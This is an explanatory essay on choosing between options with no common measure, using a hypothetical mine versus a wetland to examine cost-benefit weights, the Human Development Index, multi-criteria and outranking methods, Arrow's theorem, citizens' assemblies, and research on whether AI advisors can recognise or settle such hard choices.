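The experts acknowledged their dashboard's main weakness, which is that it can't show whether the country is better off overall when one indicator improves and another gets worse. Bizikova, of the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), adds that a long list may be of little use beyond a small circle of officials and campaigners, whereas anyone can remember a single growth rate. People who find 31 numbers too many may go back to GDP.

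For that reason, the group also recommended developing a few headline figures, but its members couldn't agree on any. One candidate was household income, adjusted upwards in countries with less inequality than a fixed benchmark and downwards in those with more. Another would make further deductions for poor health or a poor environment. Researchers have estimated how much income people would trade for a longer life, but nobody has worked out the weights for some of the other deductions.

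Governments are now divided over the same question. Their talks began in May, led by Guyana and Spain, and a paper summarising more than 160 submissions followed in September. According to the United Nations (2026), some contributors want no headline number, some want a few, and others want a single index. The talks resumed on 10 November, led by Spain and Malaysia, to negotiate a General Assembly resolution. When the talks began, Tsuyuki-Tomlinson (2026) warned in *Towards A New Compass of Progress* that they may take years. Countries can use the indicators in the meantime, and by July Mexico had mapped 21 of the 31.

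### What an index trades away

The best-known single index is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the UN Development Programme has published since 1990. It combines life expectancy, education and income. Until 2010 it was the plain average of three scores between 0 and 1. The programme then switched to the geometric mean, the cube root of their product, so that a high score on one could no longer fully make up for a low score on another.

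Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated how much extra income would keep a country's index the same if its people lived a year less. The answer was about $9,000 a person in the richest countries and 51 cents in Zimbabwe. A Zimbabwean policy that took a year off the average life and added 52 cents to the average income would therefore have raised the country's index.

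When scores are multiplied, the effect of a change in one score depends on its percentage size. Zimbabwe's income of about $176 a head was barely above the $163 at which the income score was zero. An extra dollar raised that score by about 7 per cent, while an extra year of life raised the longevity score by a little under 4 per cent, so half a dollar raised the index as much as a year of life. The change of formula lowered the value of longevity in all but eight of the 169 countries, although it was meant to limit how far income could make up for poor health.

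In an exchange published as NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Ravallion pointed out that nobody can praise an index for limiting substitution and also dismiss its trade-offs as unimportant, since the limits and the trade-offs are the same thing. He proposed a different formula. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* agrees that his formula's trade-offs are more sensible, but finds that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly. A formula that fits people's opinions about trade-offs may not fit their opinions about the final ranking.

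No method of choosing the weights is neutral. The expert group calls equal weights, which the HDI uses, easy to explain but essentially arbitrary. Statistical methods can derive weights from patterns in the data, but this hides the value judgement. Panels of experts or citizens make the judgement openly, though the result depends on who is on the panel. Researchers can also infer weights from what people choose or how satisfied they are with their lives, but this has the same difficulties as the wetland survey.

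An index with a physical unit has the same problem. The ecological footprint converts everything a population consumes and throws away into the area of land needed to support it. Munda observes that Rome could reduce its footprint by turning the Coliseum into a wood. Nobody proposes this, because people care about things other than land. Munda accepts that the footprint gets people's attention, and thinks that is its real purpose.

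### A weighted score for the mine

Many governments use a more flexible method, multi-criteria analysis, in which officials score each option on several criteria and then weight the scores. The UK government's *Use of MCDA in options appraisal of economic cases* describes it as particularly effective when some criteria are numerical, others are not, and several groups have a stake in the result.

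Officials often give the best option on each criterion a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0. The small mine earns 180 million dollars a year against the full mine's 300 million, so it scores 0.6 for income. It emits half as much CO2, which gives it 0.5, and spares 700 of the 1,000 hectares, which gives it 0.7. If *k* is the weight on income, and CO2 and wetland share the rest equally, the totals are:

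| | Weight | Full mine | Small mine | No mine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | *k* | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| CO2 | (1 − *k*)/2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Wetland | (1 − *k*)/2 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | *k* | 0.6 | 1 − *k* |

The small mine scores 0.6 whatever the weights, because it provides 60 per cent of the income and, on average, 60 per cent of the environmental protection. The full mine scores highest if income has a weight above 0.6, and building no mine scores highest if income has a weight below 0.4. Everyone whose weight falls between those figures can support the small mine without agreeing on an exact weight.

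Critics object that the weights are just hidden prices, and for this kind of score they are right. If income has a weight of 0.6 and the other two criteria have 0.2 each, the full 300 million dollars a year counts three times as much as 1,000 hectares, which implies a price of 100 million dollars a year for the hectares. The same calculation gives a price for CO2.

| Weight on income | Implied price of a tonne of CO2 | Implied price of a hectare, per year | Best option |
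|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $64 | $64,000 | Full mine |
| 0.6 | $100 | $100,000 | Full and small mine tie |
| 0.5 | $150 | $150,000 | Small mine |
| 0.4 | $225 | $225,000 | Small mine and no mine tie |

These prices leave out building costs. Spreading those costs evenly over the 20 years would lower the prices by a third but leave the scores unchanged, since the small mine also costs 60 per cent as much to build. Even weighting CO2 and wetland equally is a judgement that a hectare of wetland matters as much as 1,000 tonnes of CO2 a year. The only reason for that rate is that the full mine happens to destroy 1,000 hectares and emit a million tonnes a year.

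Martinez-Alier and colleagues accept the objection for methods that let a good score on one criterion make up for a bad score on another, and they regard cost-benefit analysis as a special case of these methods. However, the prices in a cost-benefit analysis usually come from what people would pay, which gives rich households more influence, while the weights in a score can come from a minister who has to defend them or from citizens with one vote each.

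### How a new option can change the order

The meaning of a weight also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose income has a weight of 0.7 and the company submits another plan that would earn 600 million dollars a year and do the same damage as the full mine. The new plan scores 1 for income, so the full mine's income score falls from 1 to 0.5 and the small mine's from 0.6 to 0.3.

| | New plan | Full mine | Small mine | No mine |
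|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total before the new plan | – | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Total after the new plan | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

The small mine now ranks above the full mine, though neither has changed. Analysts call this rank reversal. It wouldn't matter if the ministry could license the new plan, which ranks above both. But if the new plan proved unworkable and officials moved to the next option on the list, they would choose the small mine, even though they would have chosen the full mine had the new plan never been proposed. Someone who opposed the full mine could even submit an unrealistic plan to bring this about.

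The reversal happens because the weight of 0.7 used to cover a range of $300 million and now covers $600 million, so each dollar counts for half as much. This doubles the implied price of a tonne from $64 to $129, though nobody decided to change it. To keep the price at $64, officials would have to raise the weight on income to about 0.82, which would put the full mine ahead again by 0.41 to 0.35.

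Officials can therefore avoid rank reversal by fixing the ends of each scale before they see the options. Alternatively, they can ask people how much the difference between the worst and best options matters on each criterion, and ask again whenever that range changes. They can't sensibly ask whether income is more important than wetlands in general, because the answer has no definite meaning until somebody specifies how much income and how many hectares.

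### Outranking

Outranking methods, which the French mathematician Bernard Roy began to develop in the 1960s, compare options in pairs instead of adding up their scores. One option outranks another if it does at least as well on criteria that together carry enough weight, and isn't far worse on any of the others. The difference that counts as "far worse" is called a veto threshold.

Suppose income has a weight of 0.6, the other two criteria have 0.2 each, and an option needs 0.6 to outrank another. Without a veto, income alone decides the ranking, and the full mine outranks both alternatives. Now suppose a veto prevents any option from outranking another that spares at least 500 more hectares. The full mine no longer outranks either alternative, because it destroys 700 more hectares than the small mine and 1,000 more than no mine. The small mine still outranks no mine, because it destroys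 only 300 more hectares. Nothing outranks either mine, so the ministry is left with a choice between the two.

A method that can leave two options unranked may disappoint a minister who wanted an answer, but it suits people who think some options really are incommensurable. Vetoes also let a ministry apply strong sustainability in part, because no amount of income can make up for wetland loss beyond the veto threshold.

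The threshold is a value judgement, and changing it can change the result. With a threshold of 250 hectares, no option outranks another, so all three remain. Outranking also avoids prices by ignoring some information about amounts. In this simple version, without the veto, the full mine outranks the small one whether it earns 120 million dollars a year more or one dollar more. Analysts can add rules that disregard small differences, but they then have to decide how small a difference must be to disregard it.

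### Arrow's theorem

Votes can also go round in circles, whether the voters are criteria or people. Imagine three ministers who rank the options as follows.

| Minister | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Full mine | Small mine | No mine |
| Planning | Small mine | No mine | Full mine |
| Environment | No mine | Full mine | Small mine |

The environment minister thinks any mine would ruin the valley, so if the country builds one, it should at least get the full income. The ministers prefer the full mine to the small mine, the small mine to no mine, and no mine to the full mine, each time by two votes to one.

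Whoever sets the order of the votes can get any of the three results. If the ministers first vote on the two mines and then compare the winner with no mine, they end up with no mine. If they start with the small mine against no mine, they end up with the full mine, and if they start with the full mine against no mine, they end up with the small one.

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that changing the voting rule can't remove every problem of this kind. In its usual form, his theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, for any finite group of at least two people. He set four conditions:

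- The rule produces a complete and consistent group ranking whatever rankings the individuals have.
- If everybody ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the group's.

No rule satisfies all four. Majority voting on pairs of options fails the consistent-ranking condition, as the ministers discovered. Giving points for first, second and third place avoids the circle, but the order of two options can depend on where people rank a third.

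The theorem doesn't show that every group decision is arbitrary. The circle arises only from an unusual combination of rankings, and if none of the ministers had put the small mine last, majority voting on these three options would have produced a consistent order. A group can also go beyond rankings. If the ministers could measure how much each of them cared on the same scale, they could add up the amounts. Arrow doubted that such comparisons between people were possible, while Amartya Sen showed how even partial comparisons could help.

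Arrow's theorem also applies to criteria if we treat each one as a voter. If a ministry knew only how the options ranked on each criterion, and wanted a rule that met Arrow's other conditions in every case, it would have to let one criterion always override the rest. This is less objectionable than letting one person dictate, since overruling a criterion does not wrong it. But it is still trumping, and has the same difficulties. A ministry that put preserving marsh first, for example, could not give up a square metre of it for any amount of income.

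The ministry has figures in hectares, tonnes and dollars, not just rankings. A weighted sum of those figures falls outside Arrow's theorem, but it needs weights. The theorem can't prove that income and wetland have no common measure, because it assumes that the rule doesn't use one.

### Choosing by a fair procedure

The economist Herbert Simon called a decision substantively rational if it is the right choice given the goals, and procedurally rational if the decision-maker reached it in a sensible way. A minister who licensed the small mine after reading the evidence and hearing the villagers would have been more procedurally rational than one who granted the same licence after talking only to the company.

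A good procedure is especially useful when reasons narrow a choice without settling it. For health care, Herlitz (2024), in *Incommensurability and healthcare priority setting*, proposes first using standards such as cost-effectiveness to rule out some ways of spending the money, then using a decision process to choose between the options that the standards leave incommensurable. If the three options on the mine's frontier were incommensurable, a fair procedure would settle the choice that Sen's standard of maximisation leaves open.

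Following a procedure gives the people who lose the wetland a better answer than "the minister wanted the mine." They had a say, and the company would have had to accept a decision against it too. The procedure doesn't show that the chosen option was better, and it doesn't need to. But declaring more options incommensurable leaves more decisions to the procedure. A minister who wants to avoid arguing about the evidence could declare too early that reasons can't settle the choice.

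Advocates of deliberation want ordinary people to take part as well as officials. In France, the Citizens' Convention for the Climate brought together 150 people, chosen by lot to resemble the population. President Emmanuel Macron set it up after the "yellow vest" protests, which began over a rise in fuel tax. Its members met for seven long weekends between October 2019 and June 2020. They questioned experts and worked out how to cut emissions by at least 40 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice".

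The members adopted 149 proposals. About 60 per cent voted to lower the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 kilometres an hour, which would have slowed down many of the members. But about 65 per cent rejected a proposal to cut the working week from 35 hours to 28. They made both decisions without putting a weight on income or emissions.

Macron turned down three of the proposals, including the lower speed limit and a tax on large dividends. The government weakened others. The members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the 2021 law set the limit at two and a half hours. When the members met again in February 2021 to judge the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

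The convention is good evidence that people without special training can work through a complicated trade-off and make specific choices, but weaker evidence that the public would make the same choices. People who accept such an invitation may care more about the climate than those who decline, and France didn't run a second assembly on the same question to see whether it would agree.

Deliberation is also expensive. The convention cost more than 5 million euros, which would be little to spend on making the right decision about a mine worth 4 billion dollars, but far too much to spend on every quarry and car park. Unless AI tools make assemblies much cheaper, a government could reserve them for the largest projects, or ask one assembly to set a limit or a range of weights that officials then apply to hundreds of licences.

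The risk of capture depends on the form of deliberation. A company can send staff to every public hearing, while villagers have to take the day off work, so the people who speak most at an open meeting may represent very few others. Choosing members by lot and paying them for their time, as the French did, makes this kind of capture much harder. But organisers still pick the experts who brief the members, and a one-sided selection could influence an assembly without bribery.

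Politicians also usually write the question. The French members could choose how to cut emissions by 40 per cent, but the government set that figure. If the ministry asked an assembly which of the company's two mines to license, its members could deliberate for months without considering whether to license neither.

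## Whether an AI advisor can recognise a choice that calculation leaves open

A government that can't afford a citizens' assembly for every quarry could ask an AI system to sort the applications. The system would decide the ones that facts and logic settle, such as the choice between the two sites for the small mine, and pass the rest to people. This works only if the system can tell the two kinds apart. Some philosophers argue that AI can't, because of how engineers build machines that make choices. Their argument is fairly strong for systems that optimise, but much weaker for language models, which an official would be more likely to consult.

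### Weighted sums and frontiers

An optimising system searches for the option that scores best on a numerical measure. When there are several objectives, engineers usually combine them in a weighted sum. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Kangyu Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driverless car, whose software scores each possible path for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and takes the path with the best total. Engineers adjust the weights in test scenarios until the car drives reliably. Nobody claims that the weights express a defensible view of how to share risk between passengers and pedestrians.

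The formula *M* − *wH* − *pC* for the mine is a weighted sum too. Once someone fixes *w* and *p*, it ranks any two options or scores them as equal, so the method assumes completeness. It can't represent an official who is still undecided after taking the company's $10 million saving into account.

The other standard method is to compute the Pareto frontier and stop there. Wang describes how Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of rules for sharing donated livers across the United States. They discarded the dominated rules and left policy-makers to choose among the others, which traded off deaths against regional differences in access.

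But a frontier also includes easy choices. A mine that destroyed all 1,000 hectares for a total gain of $10 million would be on the frontier alongside no mine, because it earns more, yet almost everyone would reject it. A frontier can also include two options that a person values exactly equally. A system that has to act must still pick one option. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that it can do this only by using hidden weights, breaking the tie arbitrarily or asking a human, so such methods "defer commensuration; they do not eliminate it".

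### Goodman's limit and Chang's proposal

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI can't resolve choices between options that are on a par and shouldn't try. Machine learning needs an objective function, a formula that scores each result with a single number, and two numbers can't be on a par.

Goodman's main example is a hiring program that has to be fair to men and women. Researchers have proposed more than 21 definitions of fairness, and Kleinberg and colleagues proved that three attractive conditions can't, in general, all hold at once. Goodman took the definitions to be on a par, so that people must commit to one before engineers can program it. The proof doesn't establish that they are on a par, because a definition that fails one of the conditions might still be the best for a particular job.

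A larger gap separates how a system learns from what it can express. The objective function scores the system's outputs during training, and an output can be a sentence. A developer can give a high score to "neither option is better, and they aren't equally good" whenever that answer is correct. The score measures the quality of the answer, not the value of the wetland. Goodman's argument therefore holds against a program that licenses mines by maximising a total, but not against one that writes advice.

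Goodman is more convincing about machines that learn people's values by observing their choices, an approach associated with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Suppose a ministry licenses the small mine. The ministry may have preferred that mine all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it while deliberating. Wang points out that the record of past licences looks the same in all three cases, so a system trained on it could wrongly treat an arbitrary pick as a settled preference.

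Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, treats Goodman's limit as a design problem. She expects machines to keep making choices for people, and proposes that engineers build them to recognise hard choices. In a passage that Wang quotes, she says a machine facing one should "halt its processing and await human input". Her reason is that a machine may toss a coin under uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness, but not when the options are on a par.

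To follow that rule exactly, a machine would have to distinguish parity from the three rival explanations of a failed comparison, and philosophers who study the same reactions have not agreed on which explanation is correct. A ministry could make do with knowing that the figures don't settle the choice between the mines, whichever explanation is correct.

### Wang's Identification Problem

Wang presented a more technical version of the argument at a 2026 conference on fairness and accountability in computing. It concerns AI agents, meaning systems that make decisions themselves, and it has four premises:

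1. An AI agent chooses by optimising over the options.
2. It optimises with a weighted sum or a Pareto frontier.
3. A weighted sum ranks any two options or makes them equal.
4. A frontier doesn't separate hard choices from easy ones or from ties.

The agent therefore can't identify incommensurable options. Wang calls this the Identification Problem and thinks it makes agents harder to align with human values. If all the experts on a panel agree that any value from $1 million to $10 million a hectare is permissible, an agent that uses $4 million misrepresents their view, even though they have no disagreement to resolve.

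Wang also thinks we would distrust an agent that never found a choice hard. A student of Jean-Paul Sartre, for example, had to choose between fighting the Nazis and staying with his mother. If he had found the choice easy, we would have thought something was wrong with him. This consideration is weaker because, as Wang grants, people have relied on ordinary software for decades without asking it to notice hard choices.

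Wang uses the same fact against Chang and Goodman, who in Wang's view never explain why machines need this ability. Wang also complains that they don't say which kinds of AI they mean, and that they define hard choices in terms of reasons, which Wang believes no machine responds to. Goodman covers only two branches of machine learning and wrote before ChatGPT. Wang also says they offer no constructive proposal, and that stopping to ask a human would defeat the purpose of a driverless car.

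The complaint about vagueness is fair, but the complaint about a lack of constructive proposals is harsh on Chang, who does propose that machines stop and ask a human. Waiting for a human may be dangerous on a motorway, but it does little harm in a licensing process that already takes months.

### Why language models are different

Wang concedes that the argument about optimisers may not apply directly to language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A model that advises on the mine isn't optimising over mines. It can produce text that discusses several objectives and explains why the choice is hard. Wang chose cars and livers as the main examples for this reason.

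This concession matters more to a ministry looking for an advisor than the rest of the argument does. Wang adds that such a model isn't really choosing anything, but a consultant's report doesn't choose anything either, and its conclusion that the figures leave the choice open can still be correct.

A more serious worry is that the model may only be predicting what people tend to write. If it classifies the choice as hard because people usually describe choices between mines and wetlands that way, it will do so even when every reasonable weighting favours the small mine. Wang doubts that developers could fix this by training the model on labelled examples, because few people who label data can tell incommensurable options from equal ones.

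However, a model can calculate as well as imitate. Given the mine's figures, it could work out the thresholds of about $70 and $172 a tonne of CO2, then check whether the carbon prices people defend fall on both sides of either threshold. An analyst could verify every step. The probabilities a model assigns to two answers are a poor guide to whether the choice is hard, because an even split might instead mean a tie or ignorance.

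### A panel of valuers for the mine

Wang suggests a way round the Identification Problem even for optimisers. Engineers would build an agent with several valuers, each using its own permissible set of weights. If all the valuers score the same option highest, the agent prefers it. If they all score two options equally, the agent is indifferent. If they disagree, it reports a hard choice. The idea comes from the permissible-preference account of incommensurability, which Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz illustrate with a jury.

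Suppose the valuers assessing the mine differ only in their carbon price, and that those prices run from $42 to $190 a tonne, as the central official US figures did between 2015 and 2023. If the other figures are the same as in the cost-benefit analysis at 3 per cent, the valuer at $42 chooses the full mine, one at $120 chooses the small mine, and the one at $190 chooses no mine, so the agent reports a hard choice. Adjusting the $42 for inflation does not change this result.

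The panel passes the small improvement test, because none of these three valuers changes its first choice if the company's saving adds $10 million to the full mine's present value. The saving would have to exceed $1,030 million before the valuer at $190 also chose the full mine. Unlike a Pareto frontier, the panel also identifies easy cases, since every valuer rejects a mine that destroys the whole wetland for $10 million.

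But somebody has to choose the range of prices, and official figures can support several.

| Carbon prices on the panel | Source of the range | First choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14 to $51 | 2021 figures at discount rates of 5 and 3 per cent | Full mine | Full mine |
| $76 to $120 | Older and newer methods, both at 2.5 per cent | Small mine | Small mine |
| $120 to $340 | The EPA's 2023 figures | Small mine, no mine | Hard choice |
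| $42 to $190 | Central figures, 2015 to 2023 | All three | Hard choice |

Wang says the weights should be permissible, but the panel can't determine which weights are permissible. The unanimity rule also gives the most extreme valuers a veto. A panel that included carbon prices of zero and $1,000 would report a hard choice for almost any project with sizeable emissions, which would be little help to a ministry with hundreds of applications.

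The panel can also reveal only the disagreements that its designers built into it. All the valuers between $76 and $120 choose the small mine when they use the same fixed price for the wetland. If the valuer at $120 instead raised that price by 2 per cent a year in line with incomes, the small mine would lose $15 million and the valuer would choose no mine.

Carbon prices also complicate the panel because they mix facts with values. Wang distinguishes the panel from robust optimisation, a method for cases where one set of weights is correct but nobody knows which. The valuers at $76 and $120 differ mainly because the $120 price uses newer climate research and methods, so they don't represent two equally permissible moral views. If the ministry kept only the EPA's 2023 prices, no valuer would choose the full mine, and the dispute would be between the small mine and no mine. But no valuer would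 then represent people who favour a 3 per cent discount rate.

### Wang's Resolution Problem

Wang says that an agent that recognises a hard choice resolves it only if it comes to prefer one option through deliberation, without learning any new facts. People do this by reconsidering their priorities, as Sartre's student might have done. Wang argues that no existing system can revise its own objectives in that way. Some can modify their rules for scoring results, but only within a framework that human designers set. An agent could therefore pick an option at random or ask a person, but it couldn't resolve the choice.

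Wang calls this the Resolution Problem and admits that the premise about current technology rests on expert opinion, since it is hard to prove that something doesn't exist. The argument also depends heavily on a demanding definition of "resolve". A human adviser who helps a minister think through the mine doesn't have to remake their own values, because the choice is the minister's. The Resolution Problem limits machines that decide for us, but a ministry can still get good advice from a system that has it.

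### What models choose when they have to choose

Researchers have tried to find out how language models trade values off by making them choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Each prompt described two of them, asked which the model would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked in both orders and then fitted a utility to each outcome, assuming that a model's utility for *x* varies randomly around a mean *μ*(*x*) with variance *σ*²(*x*). The chance that it chooses *x* over *y* is then

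*P* = Φ[(*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*))]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the means into a probability.

This formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, as the three ministers' votes did. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting on seven newer models. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting, but the paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour.

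These results don't show that the models have complete preferences, because the prompts allowed only two answers. Mazeika and colleagues took decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a model can be decisive for reasons unrelated to the options' merits. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that most models scored almost perfectly for completeness when they chose between investment portfolios. But high scorers did not always treat two identical portfolios alike, and some models strongly favoured an option because of its position or label.

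The formula also cannot represent incommensurable options. Suppose a model's utilities for the full mine and no mine have the same mean, and the square root in the formula is equivalent to $500 million. The formula then predicts that the model will choose the mine 50 per cent of the time, and that the $10 million saving will raise this to 50.8 per cent. If the options were incommensurable for the model, the saving might leave the figure at 50 per cent. Researchers would need about 16,000 answers to distinguish 50 from 50.8 per cent with reasonable confidence.

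### Letting a model decline

A model's answers can change a great deal when it is given a neutral option. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it ranked lives in some countries above lives in others. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for every pair. That answer could mean that the lives are equally valuable or that nobody can compare them, but equality is much more plausible here.

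In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness. The models gave these neutral answers between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. "Depends" sounds closer to "neither" than "Equal Preference" does, but it is also a sensible reply to a badly posed question. The comparisons named no amounts, so they were like asking whether income matters more than wetlands in general.

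The neutral answers seemed to carry information. When the researchers ignored them and ranked the values by the remaining answers, the ranking matched the models' forced choices in concrete dilemmas much better. For one Llama model, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, some Mistral models gave neutral answers almost every time, while Llama models mostly took sides, so the two habits can't both be good guides to which dilemmas are hard.

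The most relevant experiment for a ministry used questions with right answers. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026; a different Wang) gave four models lists of people's preferences and asked questions that the lists sometimes left open. For example, a ranking of single items often doesn't settle which of two bundles a person prefers. Similarly, an official who ranks income first, CO2 second and wetland third hasn't said whether the full mine's extra income outweighs its extra damage.

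GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open model OSS-120B nearly always filled this gap by comparing the best item in each bundle, usually without stating the assumption. They did so even when one bundle held a single item and the other held 20. Applied to the mine, that rule would let income override everything else, though the official never said it should.

Letting the models answer "not enough information" helped on some tasks. On one type of question, it made Gemini better at spotting open comparisons but led Claude to choose that answer even when the preferences determined the choice. An advisor allowed to decline may therefore decline too often. The developers have since released newer models, so these error rates may be out of date.

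### Reversals and inner disagreement

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a small improvement test. The researchers wrote 100 series of seven statements, each describing a slightly better outcome than the last, and asked models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to choose between each statement and 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed if improving a statement never made it less likely to be chosen. On average, models passed 59.5 per cent of the time, and the best, Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, passed 80.1 per cent.

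A model fails if, for example, it recommends the $4,000 million mine over no mine, but then recommends no mine over the $4,010 million mine. When the models compared two statements from the same series, they chose the improved one 97.3 per cent of the time.

Ajayi and colleagues see the reversals as evidence of incoherent values. But a chooser who found two options incommensurable and had to name one might pick arbitrarily each time, which would produce the same reversals. A pass is ambiguous too, because a model whose answers never change passes whether it has a strong preference or is insensitive to small improvements. Reversals were most common for religion and personal freedom, where people disagree deeply. That fits both incoherence and incommensurability, and those two categories contained only four of the 100 series.

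Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found something resembling Wang's panel inside ordinary models. When they asked seven models the same questions many times, no single ranking with random noise could explain the answers. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted them better. For dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, the effective number of rankings ranged from one in Gemma 4 31B to almost five in DeepSeek-R1 14B.

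Answers also varied on plain facts. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of 50 American cities, two of its rankings put Denver third and its main ranking put it 41st. Denver's population isn't a matter of values, so a ministry can't detect a hard choice just by asking a model the same question repeatedly and seeing whether its answers vary.

### A test with known answers

Wang argues that behaviour alone can't clearly separate incommensurability from equality or uncertainty. This is too pessimistic about equality, which researchers could rule out with the small improvement test. Wang is right about uncertainty, since a model that didn't know the true ranking could give the same answers as one that judged the options incommensurable. A model that had learned to sound cautious about anything controversial could also give those answers.

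Control questions would reveal the cautious habit. None of these experiments focuses on growth against the environment, but the mine's figures would provide suitable questions. The answers below leave out CO2 and give every year equal weight.

| Question | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Which site is better for the small mine? | The one with less damage |
| Which option is best if a hectare is worth between $3 million and $7 million? | Small mine |
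| Which is best if it could be worth anything from $1 million to $10 million? | The figures don't settle it |
| Is the full mine better than no mine at exactly $4 million a hectare? | They are equally good |
| Is it better after the company saves $10 million? | Yes |

Examiners could mark these answers even if they disagreed about how much wetlands are worth or whether parity exists. A model would fail the third question if it always recommended something, and the others if it always declined to. A good score wouldn't show that the model finds choices hard in the way Sartre's student did, but a ministry doesn't need evidence of that.

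The questions are easier than a real application because they give a range for what a hectare might be worth, and a company's application won't include a range that everyone accepts. If the advisor chooses $3 million to $7 million itself, it has already ruled out both the full mine and no mine, and an official who sees only the recommendation may not notice that the advisor made a value judgement.

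## Whether an AI advisor may make the value judgement

An official who noticed that the advisor had chosen the range might not mind. Ministers leave judgements to other people every day, and a system that has learned from most of the writing on wetlands may seem better placed than a minister to say what one is worth. Whether the ministry may let the system make the judgement depends on what "settling" the choice means. It could mean discovering the right answer, committing the country to one answer when the reasons don't favour any one answer, or deciding with authority, so that people who disagree have to accept the result.

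People often find the right answer, make a decision that binds others, or commit themselves to a choice without doing the other two. A doctor can discover which treatment is best and still have no right to impose it on the patient. A referee's decision stands even if the replay shows it was wrong. Someone can commit to a career as a clarinettist without having found out that a career in law would have been worse, and without binding anybody else.

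### Deferring to a better judge of values

In a 2020 survey, 62 per cent of the philosophers who answered accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are truths about value. If they are right, there may be a fact about how much income a country should give up for 1,000 hectares of marsh, and a good enough reasoner might know it.

In 2014 the philosopher David Enoch gave the best argument for deferring to such a reasoner. Imagine a person who can't tell whether a war is just, and who has a friend whose moral judgement has usually been better than their own. If they ignore the friend to preserve their own independence, they expose other people to a higher risk of being wronged. Suppose a minister gets 60 out of 100 difficult licences right and an AI advisor would get 80 right. Deferring would cut the number of wrong decisions from 40 to 20. The villagers and their descendants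 live with the wrong decisions, so a minister who insisted on deciding personally would owe them an explanation.

Alison Hills has argued that a person who takes a moral conclusion on trust doesn't understand why it is right and can't extend it to the next case. What this says about the minister's character matters little to the people who lose the marsh. The bigger problem is that a minister has to give reasons in public, and "the system told me" is not a reason. But an advisor can give its reasons along with its verdict, and a minister who finds them convincing no longer needs to defer.

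Sarah McGrath raised a more damaging objection in 2011 when she asked how anyone could identify a moral expert. We can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but we mostly judge a supposed moral expert by whether they agree with us. An AI that always agreed with the minister would add nothing, and the minister couldn't tell whether one that disagreed was right. Nobody knows how to measure the 60 and the 80 in the example.

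Existing tests measure other things. In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues asked 900 Americans to compare GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas with the answers that the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah had given in a newspaper column. The participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral and trustworthy. This shows that people like the advice, but they could also like advice that merely flatters them. Human credentials are not much help either. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their verdicts about as much as it affected other people's.

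Examiners can partly test a model's value judgements by checking whether it contradicts itself, overlooks a group that a policy harms, or gets the facts wrong. A developer could also train a model only on texts from before 1750 and see whether it concluded that slavery was wrong. That would test it against a judgement nearly everyone now shares, although a model could pass and still be a poor guide to questions that remain open. Passing such tests would be a good reason to take a model's arguments seriously, but not to accept a price it gives for a hectare without explanation.

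There may be no exact price that is morally correct anyway, since the full mine and no mine may have no common measure of value. The ministry would then still have to choose.

### Whose commitment it would be

Ruth Chang thinks people can create a reason by committing to one of two options on a par. *Ruth Chang*, an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, reports that she thinks machines can't do this for us, however sophisticated they become. She compares an AI that makes our hard choices to well-meaning parents who decide which career, city and spouse their child should have. None of the choices need be bad, but a child who followed them all would become their parents' version of who they should be.

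The comparison fits a ministry less well than a person. A country has no single will, and a minister who commits it to keeping its marshes is already choosing for millions of others. A national commitment also requires Parliament to pay for wardens, refuse the next application for similar reasons, and explain to a poor region why the jobs went elsewhere. A model can draft that policy in seconds, but whether the country is committed to it depends on what voters and later governments do.

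A parliament could try to delegate the commitment by passing a law that tells the ministry to follow the advisor whenever the figures don't settle a choice. Companies do something similar when they agree to accept an arbitrator's ruling. Parliament would then have committed itself to a procedure rather than to the wetland or the income. In Chang's terms, the country would be drifting, which she considers rational but a shame. Drifting may be sensible when the decision is about a quarry that nobody feels strongly about.

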